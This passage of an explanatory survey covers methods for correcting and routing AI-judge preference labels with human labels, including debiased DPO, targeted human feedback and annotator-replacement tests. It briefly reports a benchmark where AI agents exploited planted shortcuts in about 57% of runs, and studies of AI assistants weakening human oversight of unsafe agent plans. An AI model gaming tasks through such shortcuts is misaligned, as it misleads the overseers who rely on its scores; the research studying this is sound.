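Xia and colleagues rule this out in their theory by assuming that rewards are bounded. They also assume that human choices follow the Bradley–Terry model and that the human-labelled data covers the kinds of response that the judge labelled. Under these assumptions, the trained policy's shortfall in reward, compared with the best policy DPO could learn from accurate labels, has three sources. The first shrinks as the number of AI labels grows. The second shrinks as the number of human labels grows, and is smaller when the judge agrees with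 people more often. The third comes from errors in the density ratio and disappears if the developer knows the ratio exactly. Halving the bound on the second source takes 16 times as many human labels, or four times as many under stricter conditions. The guarantee applies to the exact minimum of the loss, which real training may not reach.

The team's second method, debiased IPO, builds on identity preference optimisation (IPO), which trains a policy to raise the probability that a person prefers its responses to the reference model's, without assuming the Bradley–Terry model. At each step, the current policy writes new responses, the judge compares them with the reference model's, and the method subtracts a correction computed from the human sample. The method updates the weights as the policy changes and reuses the same human labels. A variant, DIPO+, adds a term that uses the human labels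 alone.

### What the experiments tested

Xia and colleagues used three tasks: completing IMDb film reviews with positive sentiment (5,000 training pairs), summarising Reddit posts (14,764) and single-turn dialogue from HH-RLHF (12,478). The policies had 125 million parameters for the reviews and 1.5 billion for the other two tasks. By default, 20% of the pairs had trusted labels and the rest had labels from a deliberately biased judge. The review judge picked the first response whenever the two were close, the summary judge favoured longer summaries, and the dialogue judge favoured responses to which it assigned a higher probability. The judges agreed with the trusted labels on only 63% to 67% of pairs.

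Models, rather than people, supplied all the labels for these comparisons. A sentiment model labelled the reviews and also scored the results. For summaries and dialogue, the trusted labels came from Claude Haiku 5.5, although both datasets include human choices. Haiku then evaluated the trained policies, as did GPT-6 Luna, a model that had no part in the training.

The table gives win rates in per cent. For reviews, the opponent is the model before preference training, and for the other tasks it is a response from the dataset. "Mixed" means training on both kinds of label without correction, and "all trusted" means training on trusted labels for every pair.

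| Task and evaluator | Mixed DPO | Debiased DPO | DPO, all trusted | Mixed IPO | Debiased IPO | DIPO+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, sentiment model | 83.1 | 86.8 | 89.9 | 70.2 | 73.5 | 86.8 |
| Summaries, Haiku | 71.8 | 74.6 | 81.6 | 65.6 | 69.8 | 75.8 |
| Summaries, Luna | 71.9 | 74.1 | 77.2 | 67.7 | 67.0 | 72.2 |
| Dialogue, Haiku | 57.0 | 59.7 | 64.5 | 58.8 | 60.6 | 62.7 |
| Dialogue, Luna | 53.8 | 55.4 | 58.9 | 54.7 | 57.1 | 57.6 |

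Debiased DPO beat the mixture in every row, closing 29% to 55% of the gap to training on trusted labels. The individual gains on dialogue are uncertain because they are small and each figure has a margin of error of 1.9 points. Every figure also comes from a single trained policy. Debiased IPO improved on its mixture in four of five rows. DIPO+ did better still, but part of its gain may be unrelated to bias because, as Xia and colleagues point out, its extra term halves the effective penalty for moving away from the reference model.

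The benefit appeared even with few trusted labels. The next table shows Haiku's win rates for summaries as the share of trusted labels changes.

| Method | 5% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed DPO | 67.1 | 67.9 | 71.8 | 72.5 |
| Debiased DPO | 69.5 | 73.4 | 74.6 | 76.3 |

With 10% trusted labels, or about 1,500 pairs, the corrected method did at least as well as the mixture did with 30%. The two also scored about the same when judged by Luna. Debiased IPO was less reliable, and its win rate under Luna fell from 68.2% with 5% trusted labels to 63.5% with 30%.

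The results show that correcting the biased AI labels is better than mixing them in uncorrected, but not whether discarding them would have been better still, because no policy was trained on the trusted 20% alone. In the worked example, the plain correction stops being useful once the judge and people disagree on about 25% of pairs, and these judges disagreed with the trusted labels on 33% to 37%. The AI labels may still have helped, since training a policy is a different problem from estimating one win rate.

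Haiku's labels probably also made the task easier than human labels would have. A single model labels every pair by much the same standard, while people's standards vary from person to person and from day to day, which adds to the disagreement with the judge and makes the correction noisier. Repeating the summary experiment with the dataset's own human labels, and with people rating the results, would test the method as a developer would use it.

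### Conditions for a valid correction

The first condition is that the human labels are sound. The correction shifts the result to match the human sample, including any bias the annotators have. If they favour long responses, the corrected labels will too. Careless labelling also distorts the result, because random mistakes pull the sample's win rate towards 50% however many labels there are. Dorner and colleagues point out that crowdworkers with poor instructions may themselves need correcting against experts.

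Second, the human sample has to include the kinds of response that the correction is for. If it contains no bulleted lists, no weighting can reveal the judge's bias towards lists. If a kind of response makes up 1% of a sample of 1,000 but half of the full set, ten labels determine half the correction. Xia and colleagues avoid such extremes by limiting the weights to between 0.8 and 1.25. This keeps the correction steady but lets it adapt only slightly, which may be why using estimated weights instead of no weights improved debiased DPO's summary results by only about half a point.

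Third, the developer needs a fresh sample once the policy has changed. In the earlier example of a judge that adds 15 points for a certain feature, the average bias grew from 3 points to 15 as the feature spread from 20% of responses to all of them. A correction estimated before training would remove only 3 of those 15 points. Fully reweighting the old sample could correct all 15, by counting the responses with the feature five times and ignoring the others, but capping the weights at 1.25 would limit the correction to about 4 points. If the policy has learned something that no response in the old sample contains, only new labels can correct the resulting bias. Chen and colleagues leave this kind of shift to future work.

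### Why hard cases can't measure accuracy

The human sample also has to be random, or at least drawn with known probabilities. Auditors often prefer to read cases that look difficult because they find more errors per hour that way. But the resulting error rate applies only to those cases, so it can't be used to correct a figure for the whole set.

*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of this kind. The benchmark gives AI agents machine-learning tasks with planted shortcuts that raise the visible score but fail on hidden data. Two AI judges, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, read 1,258 runs and decided whether each agent had cheated. They agreed on 93.6% of runs (kappa 0.872) and on average classed 57.1% as cheating.

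The researchers also collected 31 human annotations without showing the annotators the judges' verdicts. They chose mostly difficult runs, especially ones on which the judges had disagreed. They then excluded unclear cases, which left 25 runs. Each judge matched the human label on 19 of them. The two judges agreed on 23 of the 25, and their shared verdict matched the human label on 18 of those 23.

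The 76% figure doesn't estimate the judges' overall accuracy, because the sample deliberately overrepresented hard runs. The 93.6% agreement doesn't measure accuracy either, because the judges share some errors. On five of the 23 runs, both gave the same verdict and the person gave the opposite one. It is unknown how common such shared errors are among the other runs. Prasad and colleagues therefore call the exercise a targeted audit of disagreements and don't present it as an estimate of accuracy. A random sample of the same size would have given an unbiased but rough one.

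An audit can concentrate on hard cases and still give an overall figure if it samples the easy ones too. The two judges disagreed on 81 runs and agreed on 1,177. Suppose people read 40 runs drawn at random from each group, and find that one judge was right on 20 of the disputed runs and 38 of the others. Its raw score is 58 out of 80, or 72.5%. Weighting each group by its size gives

$$\frac{81\times 0.50+1177\times 0.95}{1258}\approx 92\%$$

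Survey statisticians have used this approach since the 1930s. Mozer recommends using it for AI labels and putting more of the human effort into the groups where the judge's errors vary most.

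## Deciding which comparisons need a person

A random sample of human labels shows how biased an AI judge is, but it is an inefficient way to find individual mistakes. Suppose a judge is wrong on 20% of 50,000 pairs. People who relabel 3,000 pairs at random will correct about 600 errors. If they instead relabeled 3,000 doubtful pairs on which the judge is wrong 60% of the time, they would correct about 1,800. Routing means choosing whether a person or the judge labels each comparison. It helps only if the developer can predict where the judge is wrong and people do better there.

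### Finding the doubtful labels

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, look for doubtful labels with a reward model. The name stands for reinforcement learning from targeted human feedback, and most of the team works at Microsoft. Their method has five steps:

1. GPT-4o labels every pair, using written principles and a few examples.
2. A reward model trains on those labels and then scores the same pairs. The researchers subtract the rejected response's score from the chosen one's.
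3. They rank the pairs by this gap. A large positive gap means that the label fits the patterns the reward model learned from the rest of the data. A gap near zero or below it means that the label conflicts with those patterns, or that the pair shows none of them clearly.
4. Software reverses the labels with the most negative gaps. People label the pairs that come next in the ranking.
5. A new reward model trains on the human labels, each repeated several times, and on the AI labels with large gaps. The ranking then starts again.

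The team ran these rounds on a quarter of the data and used the last reward model to relabel all of it. They then trained policies with DPO on the relabelled data. The table gives each policy's win rate, in per cent, against the model before preference training, as judged by Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Training labels | HH-RLHF dialogue | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| AI only | 49.2 | 59.2 |
| AI, with some random human labels | 52.5 | 59.8 |
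| AI, with targeted human labels | 58.1 | 62.3 |
| Human only | 55.7 | 60.2 |

People supplied 6% of the labels for dialogue and 7% for summaries. Targeting those labels at selected comparisons, rather than assigning the same number at random, raised the win rate by 5.6 points on dialogue and 2.5 on summaries. The targeted mixture also beat the all-human data, which the researchers attribute to their filter removing noisy human labels. An AI evaluator may also favour a policy trained mostly on AI labels, but this can't fully explain the result, because the policies trained only on AI labels did worst.

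The human labels made little difference without the repetition and filtering in step 5. In one test on HH-RLHF, the reward model's accuracy started at 75.0%. After five rounds, it was 87.7% with the full method, 75.8% with human labels but no repetition or filtering, and 75.7% with no human labels. A few thousand corrections have little effect when many times more AI labels still contain the original errors.

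The best reward model for HH-RLHF reached 91.8%, while Google's reward models, trained entirely on human labels from that dataset, reached at most 76%. The test labels in this study were therefore probably much more consistent than ordinary annotation, and the method may save less work when annotators often disagree.

### Errors that look certain

Ranking by score gap finds labels that break the judge's usual pattern, so it can miss errors that follow the pattern. Suppose a judge picks the longer response unless the shorter one is far better. The reward model then learns to score longer responses higher. If the judge wrongly picks a padded response, the gap is large and positive, so nobody checks the label. The gap may be strongly negative when the judge correctly picks a short response, and step 4 could then reverse a correct label without human review.

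Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues do ask people to check some of the labels with large gaps, but these checks cover fewer than 0.1% of the dataset. In a dataset of 40,000 pairs, fewer than 40 checks would be enough to reveal a judge that had misunderstood the task, but if the judge was wrong on 5% of the large-gap pairs, they would find only about two errors. A developer therefore still needs the random sample described earlier, even if most of the human labels go to doubtful pairs.

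Disagreement with other models can expose some of the judge's confident mistakes. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, estimate the judge's error on a comparison as

$$s = \mu(1-p)^2 + (1-\mu)p^2$$

where $p$ is the judge's probability that a person prefers the first response, and $\mu$ is the average probability from three other models. If the judge says 0.9 and the others average 0.2, the estimated error is 0.65. If they all say 0.5, it is 0.25. The confident prediction that other models dispute therefore goes to a person before the uncertain one. This doesn't help with a bias that the other models share, such as the liking for markdown in four of Soumik's five judges.

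The judge in this study, a small Qwen model, predicted the preferences of invented individuals from their profiles. The researchers obtained the true label for 20% of comparisons and kept the judge's predictions for the rest. Policies trained on this mixture achieved 75–86% of the improvement expected from using true labels for every comparison. When the researchers instead used the judge's own uncertainty to choose which comparisons got true labels, the policies achieved 40–49%.

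The method beat the next-best one by only 0.3 to 0.5 points on a 100-point measure of how well the policy predicted preferences. The "true" labels were synthetic, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method works when people change their minds or click the wrong button. In a small check, 13 people ranked responses from four policies by how well they suited the invented people. The policy with 20% true labels had almost the same average rank as the one with all true labels (2.30 and 2.31), although the policy with all true labels came first more often.

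Ding and colleagues also let the developer decide whose preferences matter most. When they doubled the weight of a randomly chosen tenth of the invented people, that group received more than a third of the human labels. Its labels became 9 to 10 points more accurate by the researchers' measure, but accuracy fell on average and for the tenth of people whom the labels represented worst. A developer whose router simply minimises total error also makes such a choice, but less visibly.

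In *Labels or Preferences?*, Dong, Hou and colleagues (2026) propose a method for dividing a budget between having people provide correct answers and having them choose between AI outputs.

### Whether people do better

Sending a pair to a person helps only if the person is more likely to be right than the AI. Researchers can't easily test this on matters of taste, so they use questions with known answers. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, compared people with an AI at checking facts in 1,918 sentences written by Gemini. Both could search the web. The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences, individual people on 75.1%, and the majority vote of several people on 80.6%.

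The people were still useful where the AI was unsure. The team ran the AI 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence as the share of runs that gave the most common verdict. On the 280 sentences where this share was 62% or less, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the human majority 71.3%. Using the human verdict on those sentences and the AI's on the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The gain is modest because those sentences were only 15% of the total.

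A larger study, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), was less encouraging. The researchers collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions. The tasks included spotting deception, unsafe plans by AI agents and factual errors. The researchers deliberately chose datasets that models found hard, so the scores don't describe typical work. The majority verdict of three people was right on 62.5% of questions, and Anthropic's Sonnet model was right on 65.3%.

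People were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of the questions, and the reverse was true on 15.5%. A perfect router, which sends each question to whichever of them would get it right, would therefore raise accuracy from Sonnet's 65.3% to 78.0%. Adding people to a model also helped more than adding a second model, because people's errors overlapped less with the model's. The error correlation was 0.41 between people and a model, and 0.60 between Sonnet and Gemini.

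No practical router came close to the perfect one. The researchers tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure, calibration and human–model pairing. Even when they picked the best routing rule for each combination after seeing the test results, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of the better source alone. One reason was that Sonnet's stated confidence was higher for a random correct answer than for a random wrong one only 73% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Google DeepMind used a single task and a confidence measure that matched the AI's accuracy fairly well, so its success may not carry over to a mixture of tasks.

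People corrected many of the models' errors on questions about deception, but on questions about bias and fairness the models were much more often the ones that were right. A developer could use results like these to assign whole categories of questions to people or models. This needs only a small labelled sample from each category and no confidence scores for individual questions. But the categories came from particular datasets, so the pattern might not hold for other questions about deception or fairness.

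### AI help for human reviewers

Another way to combine human and AI judgment is to give reviewers an AI assistant. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that a reviewer who receives a persuasive explanation might always defer to the AI, which would remove the benefit of asking a person. Jain and colleagues tested ten forms of assistance and found this over-reliance when the assistant showed its explanation, verdict and confidence.

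Showing only search results and quotations worked better. When raters had this help on the 280 uncertain sentences, the combined accuracy of people and the AI rose from 89.3% to 91.3%. That implies people got about 85% of those sentences right, up from 71%. But as the raters gained practice, the evidence stopped helping them, and the more leading forms of help made them less accurate.

Shi and colleagues found that an assistant can make people less useful as a check while barely changing overall accuracy. They tested two kinds of help. In one, Sonnet offered up to three possible answers in random order, with reasons. In the other, Gemini broke the task into smaller questions and filled in the answers it was confident about. The table compares the accuracy of three-person majorities with and without help.

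| Questions | No help | Possible answers from Sonnet | Smaller questions from Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 62.5% | 61.7% | 64.5% |
| Those Sonnet got wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% | – |
| Those Gemini got wrong | 36.2% | – | 21.8% |

Help raised people's accuracy by 7.3 points with Sonnet and 11.5 with Gemini on questions that the model got right. People mostly moved towards the model's answer, whether or not it was correct. When Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but another of its suggestions was right, people who picked one of the suggestions chose the right one only 11% of the time on a test of deception and 16% on a test about values. Gemini's method was meant to leave the hard parts to people, but it filled in 96% of the answers on a dataset about cultural knowledge.

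This is a poor trade-off for oversight, because a human label adds something only where the model is wrong. For example, people without help recognised 89.7% of detailed unsafe plans by AI agents, compared with 81.2% and 84.9% with the two kinds of help. The researchers caution that these comparisons between conditions don't prove that the assistance caused the differences. The assistants also lacked web search, which the models had when working alone on two of the datasets.

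Written critiques have a similar limit. Jain and colleagues cite CriticGPT, an OpenAI model that criticises other models' answers. It outperformed individual people, but people working with it did no better than the model alone. They also cite research in which asking people to decide before seeing the AI's advice reduced over-reliance. For preference labels, a developer could record a person's first choice, then show them the evidence and record any change. The first choices would be independent of the AI, and comparing them with the final choices would show whether the evidence corrected errors or only increased agreement with the AI.

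### A test for replacing an annotator

Routing handles one comparison at a time, but a developer may instead want to know whether an AI judge can take over a whole task. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a test that gives a yes-or-no answer. At least three people and the judge label the same 50 to 100 items, and the test checks whether the judge agrees with the group about as well as a member of the group does.

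It removes one annotator, $j$, and compares both $j$ and the judge with the people who remain. On each item, the one whose label matches more of the remaining labels does better, and ties are common. Let $\rho_j^{\text{AI}}$ be the share of items on which the judge does at least as well as $j$, and $\rho_j^{\text{human}}$ the share on which $j$ does at least as well as the judge. Ties count towards both. The statistic is

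$$t_j = \frac{\bar d_j - \varepsilon}{s_j/\sqrt{n}}, \qquad \bar d_j = \rho_j^{\text{human}} - \rho_j^{\text{AI}}$$

where $n$ is the number of items, $s_j$ is the standard deviation of the item-by-item differences, and $\varepsilon$ is the margin by which the judge may fall short. A sufficiently negative $t_j$ counts as a win over annotator $j$. The researchers repeat this for every annotator and correct for the number of tests. If the judge wins against at least half of the annotators, it may replace them.

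The margin exists because AI labels are cheaper. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 when the annotators are experts, 0.15 when they are skilled and 0.1 when they are crowdworkers. Suppose the judge does better than an annotator on 12 of 100 items, worse on 18 and equally well on 70. Then $\rho^{\text{AI}}$ is 0.82, $\rho^{\text{human}}$ is 0.88 and the difference is 0.06. The judge wins with the margin for experts, where $t$ is about −2.6, but not with the margin for crowdworkers, where $t$ is about −0.7. A judge can therefore pass against experts even if it is somewhat worse than they are.

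The researchers tried six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on ten datasets. On nine of them, at least one model passed with some form of prompt. The dataset closest to preference labelling was MT-Bench, where experts compared conversations with chatbots. With a plain prompt, no model won against any of the MT-Bench annotators. GPT-4o matched or beat a randomly chosen annotator on 77% of items, but the margin of error was wide. Each annotator had labelled only about 82 items, and most items had only two annotators, so removing one left a single person to compare with.

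### A version for ordinary preference data

Large preference datasets rarely have the same people label every item, which the original test requires. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, removed that requirement. Their version repeatedly draws a random set of items and three human labels for each, then replaces one of the three with the judge's label. It compares agreement before and after using Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does but works with several annotators and missing labels. The judge passes if

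$$\alpha_{\text{mixed}} - \alpha_{\text{human}} + 0.1\,(1-\alpha_{\text{human}}) > 0$$

in at least 95% of the random draws. In other words, replacing one person may increase disagreement by at most a tenth.

On MultiPref, a dataset of preferences between AI responses, alpha among people was 0.28, so the allowed loss was about 0.07. Replacing one person with Gemini 3.1 Pro raised alpha to 0.33. Using the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B instead lowered it to 0.12, a drop of more than twice the allowed loss.

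Across 20 datasets and 18 models, judges that reasoned step by step passed in 71 of 201 cases, or 35%. The figure rose to 47% when the researchers counted each judge's best prompt, a more generous measure because they chose the prompt after seeing the results. Results varied widely by task, from the sentiment of restaurant reviews, where every judge passed, to persuasiveness and hate speech, where none did. About 100 items were often enough to determine whether a judge passed.

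One dataset of photographs had official labels, so Omar and colleagues could check whether the test picked accurate judges. They tried 45 combinations of model and prompt. Eight of the nine that were at least as accurate as the average person passed, and none of the other 36 did.

A pass means less when people hardly agree, because the judge can then lower their agreement only a little. In simulations, a judge that answered at random began to pass once human alpha fell below 0.1. The researchers recommend using the test only when alpha is at least 0.2. Several of their preference datasets were below that, including choices between AI-generated images (0.12) and between videos (0.04).

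Both tests also compare the judge with one person, but a developer may plan to replace all the annotators. Suppose each annotator is right 75% of the time and the judge 80%. The judge beats any one annotator, but the majority of three annotators with independent errors is right 84% of the time. The judge's errors may also all be biased in the same direction. Passing these tests is good evidence that the judge can serve as one more annotator, but weaker evidence that it can supply every label in a training set.

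### Which people

How well AI labels agree with people depends on who those people are. *Jury Duty* (Lee, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) introduces VOIR DIRE, a benchmark of 626 images of food, fashion and architecture, half with American subjects and half with mainland Chinese ones. Each image comes with a question of judgement, which annotators answered on a five-point scale. Such judgements can differ between the two cultures. For example, Americans tend to associate convenience-store food with low quality, while in mainland China such shops are a source of fresh, reliable meals.

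Five American and five Chinese annotators rated every item. They agreed well within each group, with an alpha of 0.86 among the Americans and 0.74 among the Chinese. But the correlation between the two groups' average ratings was −0.12, and the averages differed by 1.77 points on a typical item. Both groups recognised which culture each image came from, so they disagreed about how to judge the images rather than about what the images showed.

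The researchers chose many items because they expected them to divide the groups, so −0.12 doesn't measure how often Americans and Chinese people disagree in general. On 266 of the 626 items, both groups gave clearly high ratings or both gave clearly low ones. Ten people can't represent two countries either, and all ten knew both cultures well. The benchmark does show that high agreement within one group is no evidence that another group would agree with it.

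Six AI judges rated the same images. On average, their ratings were 1.37 points from the American ones and 1.03 from the Chinese ones. For images of Chinese subjects, the distances were 1.83 and 0.94. This is largely because the judges rarely gave a rating of 1 or 2, so they tended to match the more lenient group, which on the disputed items was usually the Chinese one. Telling the judges to answer as an American helped only partly, and giving them examples of American or Chinese ratings made the remaining lean worse. Models from American and Chinese companies differed only slightly.

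A developer who validated one of these judges against only the Chinese annotators would get a much better result than one who used only the Americans. Pooling the groups doesn't solve this, because if one group rates an image 2 and the other rates it 4, the average of 3 matches neither group's rating. Lee, Sharma and colleagues recommend reporting agreement with each group separately.

A replacement test can hide such a division too. Omar and colleagues simulated a larger and a smaller group of annotators, and found that a judge that followed the larger group and ignored the smaller one usually passed. They suggest running the test within each group when the labels are meant to represent both. That requires a record of who labelled what and at least three labels per item from each group, which many public datasets don't have.

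### Stress as a possible source of bias

The same person may also judge differently under stress. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer the untested hypothesis that annotators under lasting strain come to prefer responses that give immediate comfort and unconditional validation. If a share $f$ of the labels comes from people in that state, and the strain makes them $\delta$ more likely to choose such a response, the overall rate shifts by $f\delta$. With invented values of $f = 20\%$ and $\delta = 15$ percentage points, the shift is 3 points. Between two otherwise equal responses, the comforting one would then win 53% of the time, which corresponds to a score gap of 0.12. At $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy would produce the comforting response about 3.3 times as often as the other.

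Most evidence of strain comes from content moderation and safety labelling, where workers see violent or abusive material. Some of the same companies and workers may also produce preference labels, but public reports don't show how often workers move between the two kinds of work.

The hypothesis predicts that annotators will choose validating responses more often the longer they are exposed to distressing material, and that the trained models will show the pattern mainly when users are in distress. Testing the first prediction requires records that AI companies and their contractors hold. An experiment could compare annotators working under neutral and stressful conditions, though it would need ethical review because it could harm the participants.

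The planned study will start with a pilot on three successive versions of Tulu 3 8B, an open model. Each version will answer 200 prompts five times. The prompts cover trauma, loneliness, neutral questions, and borderline cases between emotional support and refusal for safety reasons. Software will then measure features such as how early a response offers validation. The pilot can test whether these measurements are reliable, but not whether stress caused any change. GPT-4o made preference judgements for this model's training, so any change after that stage could come from GPT-4o's preferences.

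### Inattention and hidden AI use

Even a well-chosen group of annotators may not do the work properly. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) compared people and language models at deciding whether "they" refers to one person or several. The researchers had to discard the answers of 23 of their 41 crowdworkers for inattention and poor quality but still paid everyone, so the cost of 100 usable answers rose from $40.98 to $93.33. Local students cost $68.75 per 100 answers and were right 80.8% of the time, against 68.5% for crowdworkers who called themselves experts in English. The student group was too small for this difference to be statistically significant.

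Filters for inattention may miss an annotator who pastes the task into a chatbot, because the answers may be fast, consistent and plausible. The developer then pays human prices for AI labels, and the check on the AI judge becomes weaker. In the earlier example of a judge that overstated a model's win rate by 7 points, suppose that 30% of the "human" labels were copies of the judge's own. The measured bias would be only 4.9 points, and the correction would leave the other 2.1 in place. The judge would also be more likely to pass a replacement test, since some of the labels it was compared with would be its own.

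High agreement between annotators can't rule this out, because people who use the same chatbot will agree. A developer could have some annotators label a random set of pairs in a supervised session without AI tools, and compare their choices with those of annotators working remotely as usual on the same pairs. If the remote annotators agreed with the AI judge much more often than the supervised ones did, the developer would have reason to suspect that they were using AI.
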